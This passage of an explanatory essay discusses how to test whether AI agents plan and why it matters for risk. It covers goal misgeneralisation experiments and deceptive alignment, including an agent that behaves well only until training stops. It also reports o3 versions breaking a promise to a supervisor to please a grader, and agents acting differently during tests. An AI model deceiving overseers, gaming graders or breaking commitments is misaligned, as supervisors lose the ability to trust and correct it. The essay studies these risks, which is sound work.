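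Failing the strong test would not rule out planning, because a planner might misunderstand the new rule. The likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32, which lowers the probability that the system is a planner from 50 to 24 per cent.

Repeating the weak test may add little or no evidence, because the results may not be independent. If they were, ten passes would have a combined ratio of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. But suppose half of all recognisers know rules broad enough for every unfamiliar position in the test and the other half always fail, while 80 per cent of planners always pass and the rest always fail. Ten passes would then have a ratio of 1.6, the same as one pass.

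*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example in which 1,309 patients took the same bowel cancer test twice. One positive result had a likelihood ratio of about 9, so multiplying the ratios for two positive results would give about 82. But 8 of the 10 patients with cancer and 63 of the 1,299 without it tested positive both times, which gives a ratio of about 16. This figure is rough because so few patients had cancer.

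Tests of planning can be correlated too. An agent with broad rules may do well on both misleading and unfamiliar positions and also receive a high fitted depth. *Honey authenticity*, which discusses forensic reports on food, suggests the cautious approach of counting only one of two strongly correlated results. With enough reference systems, researchers could instead measure how often planners pass the tests together and how often recognisers do.

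### An order for testing an unknown agent

1. Find out what the agent learned from, what information it receives and whether a search program runs outside the network. Choose test goals and rules that did not appear in its training.
2. Run the tests on the reference systems. Decide in advance what will count as a pass, and estimate the likelihood ratios.
3. Check that the agent knows the rules and can follow a new goal when one step is enough. If it can't, its later failures will say little about planning.
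4. Try misleading and unfamiliar positions. These tests are cheap, but count them together as one weak result unless the reference systems show that they are independent.
5. Change the goal in some trials and the rules in others. Switch off learning and record the agent's first action.
6. Repeat the trials that the agent passed with fewer forward passes, internal steps or written words. See whether longer plans need more computation.
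7. Look for a plan in the network's activity. Replace it with a workable plan, a plan that fails and a random change of the same size. If the network's activity is not accessible, edit the written reasoning instead, although this cannot rule out hidden look-ahead.
8. Erase the plan and change the goal and the rules again. If the agent still acts well in familiar situations but no longer adjusts to the changes, it probably needed the plan to adjust.

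## Why would it matter for risk whether an agent plans?

Testing an agent this thoroughly is worthwhile only if the answer changes what people should expect from it. The main arguments that it does go back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

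This definition is stricter than Bush and colleagues' definition of planning because it requires an explicit objective. The Sokoban agent would be a borderline case, since researchers have found no stored values for its plans.

Training is also a search, through the possible settings of a network. If the resulting network searches too, its search has its own objective, and programmers set only the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, an agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

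### When would training produce a planner?

Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search mainly in varied environments, and illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. Training has a total amount of optimisation P to spend. The network can add an amount x by searching at the moment of choice, but training has to spend f(x) to give it that ability. Each situation then receives:

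(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose P is 1,000, and training a network to search uses 500 of it but adds 10 for each kind of situation. With 10 kinds, each receives 100 without learned search and 60 with it. With 100 kinds, each receives 10 without learned search and 15 with it, so search becomes the better option. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

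They also suggested that a network trained to play chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's network partly supports this, since it looks ahead in some positions, but there is much less evidence that it compares lines of play.

### A wrong goal, pursued well

The best-known argument for treating planners as more dangerous has four steps:

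1. Training rewards behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation.
2. An agent may therefore learn a goal that its designers did not intend.
3. When the two goals conflict in a new situation, a planner can work out how to achieve the one it learned.
4. A recogniser has no familiar pattern to follow there, so it is more likely to fail without direction, which usually does less harm.

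Experiments support the first two steps. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often missing the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from goal misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen at once.

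Competence can make such a failure worse. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points, although it could observe the losses. Acting randomly would usually have scored 0 or 1, which was better than following the wrong partner. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

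But these experiments also undermine the fourth step. Running to the right and following a partner do not require a plan, and Langosco and colleagues used ordinary feedforward networks. Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model that had seen ten examples of sums with two unknown values. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it replied "What's 6?" because the model's replies in every example had included a question before the answer. A recogniser can therefore also pursue a wrong goal competently if its learned responses apply broadly enough.

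An agent that plans can find methods that never came up in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that has learned to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor. Later, the robot finds that it can get more by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant. A pattern recogniser that had only learned to vacuum dusty floors would probably leave the plant alone.

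*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent with one component that predicts what its actions will do and another that judges the results. If the judgements are wrong, better knowledge of the world can make the problem worse, because better predictions help the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. An agent can pursue a wrong goal without planning, but planning still adds to the risk because it lets the agent do so in more situations.

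More varied training can help an agent learn the right goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a method that concentrates on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, which gives rare conflicts between goals far more weight than they would have in an average score. In simple grid worlds, this made agents more likely to keep the intended goal, though the method did not always find the solution the theory calls for.

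### Deception by prediction or by habit

Another argument is that strategic deception requires planning. To deceive someone strategically, an agent has to predict how that person will react to different actions and choose accordingly, which it cannot do if it represents nothing beyond its next action.

Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent will run five times, and training stops after the second run. If it goes to B during training, training changes its goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three. A planner that understood this would behave well until training ended.

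They call this deceptive alignment and set three conditions for it. The agent must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its network, understand what training selects for, and expect the threat of being changed to go away. Reward could not directly teach the agent to switch goals after training, because reward no longer affects the network by then. The agent would have to work out the advantage of waiting or pick up the idea elsewhere.

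A language model could easily learn deceptive behaviour from text. People have written a great deal about lies, bluffs and machines that turn on their makers, and a model might reproduce such behaviour without predicting how anyone will react. A chess player can likewise set a trap from a book without understanding it. Deceptive behaviour is therefore weak evidence of planning, and an agent that cannot plan may still deceive.

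But the chess player won't know what to do if the opponent declines the bait in a way the book does not cover. Copied deception should also fail when a supervisor makes an unfamiliar check, whereas a planner could adapt. The argument therefore holds for deception that adjusts to new circumstances. Even that kind of deception may not require much search, because one accurate prediction about a supervisor might be enough.

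### How much good behaviour in tests proves

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without causing harm. If its future tasks come from the same source, and it behaves as it did in the tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it will cause harm in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of them. The tests are weak evidence about how it will behave on different kinds of tasks, whether or not it plans.

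Planning makes an agent's past behaviour less informative because a small change in its surroundings can make a new way of reaching its goal worthwhile. The cleaning robot might pass every test in rooms without plants, then act differently in a room with one. If testers knew the robot was a recogniser, they could look for things that resemble a dusty floor. If it were a planner, they would have to think of every way to get dust into a vacuum cleaner, including ways that look nothing like cleaning. An agent that can predict how people will use its test results may also have a reason to behave differently during tests.

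This argument holds up better against the replies than the others do. It assumes only that testers are unsure which goal the agent has, not that the goal is wrong. It also doesn't require the agent to deceive anyone, since the robot may never have had a plant within reach.

### Planning by the whole system

Planning can happen outside the network. Leela's search program compares many lines of play, and would do so even if the network only recognised patterns. Similarly, software can prompt a language model to propose several actions and predict the result of each, then carry out the best one. Testing the network alone would miss this planning, so researchers need to test the whole system.

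Hubinger and colleagues see a possible advantage in giving a system a built-in search program. This reduces the benefit of learning to search inside the network, and programmers can specify the objective or train it directly. They can also record which options the program considered. But if the system learns its objective from examples, that objective can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

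One could also object that dividing agents into planners and recognisers is misleading, because planning is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades several abilities separately. Its scale for purpose runs from purely reactive behaviour to keeping a goal despite distractions, and another scale measures foresight. The grades serve as thresholds for managing risk.

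This is a good objection to an all-or-nothing label, but the risk is also a matter of degree. It depends on how far ahead an agent plans, how many kinds of situation it plans in, and what it can do. The Sokoban agent poses no threat because it only plans routes for boxes on a small board. Hubinger and colleagues also concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent goal.

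### Measuring how firmly language models pursue goals

The arguments about wrong goals matter less if today's models hardly pursue goals at all. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

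In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using an instrument that gave noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's measuring ability by testing it on measurement alone. If random choices gave a tower of 15 centimetres, full use of that ability would give 17.5, and the model built one of 17, its score would be (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15), or 0.8.

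Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Instructions that encouraged the models helped only somewhat.

A model can score high without planning, since one that only recognised patterns would also score 1 if it made full use of its habits. The measure covers only goals stated in the instructions, so a model that cut corners to finish quickly might be pursuing another goal well. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers tested them without surrounding software.

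*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also uses a probe to decode the internal map that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B forms as it navigates a grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore come from an inaccurate map, although some wrong moves would be right on the decoded map by chance.

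The model also seemed to hold a rough plan. A decoder predicted its next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. But changing the activity of a single layer did not alter the model's choices, so the researchers could not show that it used this plan. Habits also interfered, as when the model picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs in a maze with no door.

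Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently, as they would if they pursued a wrong goal, or unpredictably. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, while one whose wrong answers vary also has variance. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of models' errors the longer the models reasoned or acted. This held even among attempts at the same question. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

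This seriously challenges arguments that assume a coherent planner. But accidents can be harmful too, and a model trying to get a good score might also look inconsistent if it tried a different trick each time. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to the pursuit of good scores in training and tests.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

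The best evidence that training can give a language model an unintended goal comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). Højmark and colleagues studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In such training, an automatic grader scores the model's answers. A model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to help users whenever the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers had to make these two goals conflict to tell them apart.

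They did this in three steps:

1. Make two copies of the same version of o3. Train one on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. Train the other on documents with the preferences reversed.
2. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks that do not mention these preferences.
3. Compare how often each copy uses a given style. If both lean towards the style they believe the grader prefers, the model sides with the grader.

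The researchers first tried describing only one party's preference, but this did not work because a model that learned what the grader liked could infer that users liked it too. Describing opposite preferences prevents that inference. They then tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right party. The main exception was a model trained to please users.

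Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or invented European laws. Their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

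| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents. It became much more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but learning that leadership wanted honesty made little difference.

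A concern with the grader can spread during training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows how reinforcement learning can amplify a trait that the reward does not target. As an invented example, suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20 per cent of its attempts, and that 60 per cent of these succeed, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If training kept only the successful attempts, 27 per cent of those kept would involve thinking about the grader.

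More varied training may not prevent this. Moving the coin taught the game agents that running right was the wrong goal, but an agent that tries to please the grader earns reward in every environment. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, greater variety makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely. Hubinger and colleagues similarly expected variety to favour learned search.

The experiment is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so o3 had no example to imitate. Like a change-of-goal test, the experiment changed what counted as success but kept the task the same. If o3 had only a fixed habit of writing code in one style, its code would not have changed when the goal did.

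It provides much less evidence of planning. "Do whatever the grader likes" could be a single broad rule. Choosing a style of code takes only one step, and breaking the promise takes slightly more. In one example, o3 reasoned that if it kept its word, the tests would fail and the grader would mark it down. That looks like judging a plan by its consequences, but Højmark and colleagues selected the example, and the written reasoning may not have determined the choice. A better test of planning would require the model to please the grader through a series of unfamiliar steps, then block one of them.

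The experiment also cannot show whether o3 pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its network. Only the second would make o3 resemble the deceptive agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. The results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the extra training might have changed the copies in other ways.

### The cost of each mistake

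If people mistake a planner for a recogniser, they may rely too much on how it performed in familiar tests. They may also block only the harmful actions they have seen, leaving other routes to harm open. The loss could be large if the agent has a wrong goal and controls something important.

Let p be the probability that an agent is a planner that would cause such a loss, L the size of the loss, and C the cost of precautions that would prevent it. The precautions are worth taking if:

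p > C / L

If the loss is 20 times the cost of the precautions, they are worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 5 per cent. It may still be above that after an agent fails a planning test. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an agent that failed the strong test still had a 24 per cent chance of being a planner. If a quarter of such planners would cause the loss, its probability would be 6 per cent.

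Mistaking an agent that recognises patterns for one that plans wastes some precautions and can cause accidents. People might give the agent an unfamiliar job because they expect it to work out the consequences, or assume it will change its behaviour as soon as they announce a new rule. After a failure, they might look for a hidden goal when the agent only needed more varied examples.

Wrongly assuming that an agent plans can do harm, and so can wrongly assuming that it doesn't, so people can make different assumptions for different decisions. They can assume the agent plans when deciding how closely to supervise it, and that it doesn't when deciding whether to trust it with an unfamiliar job.
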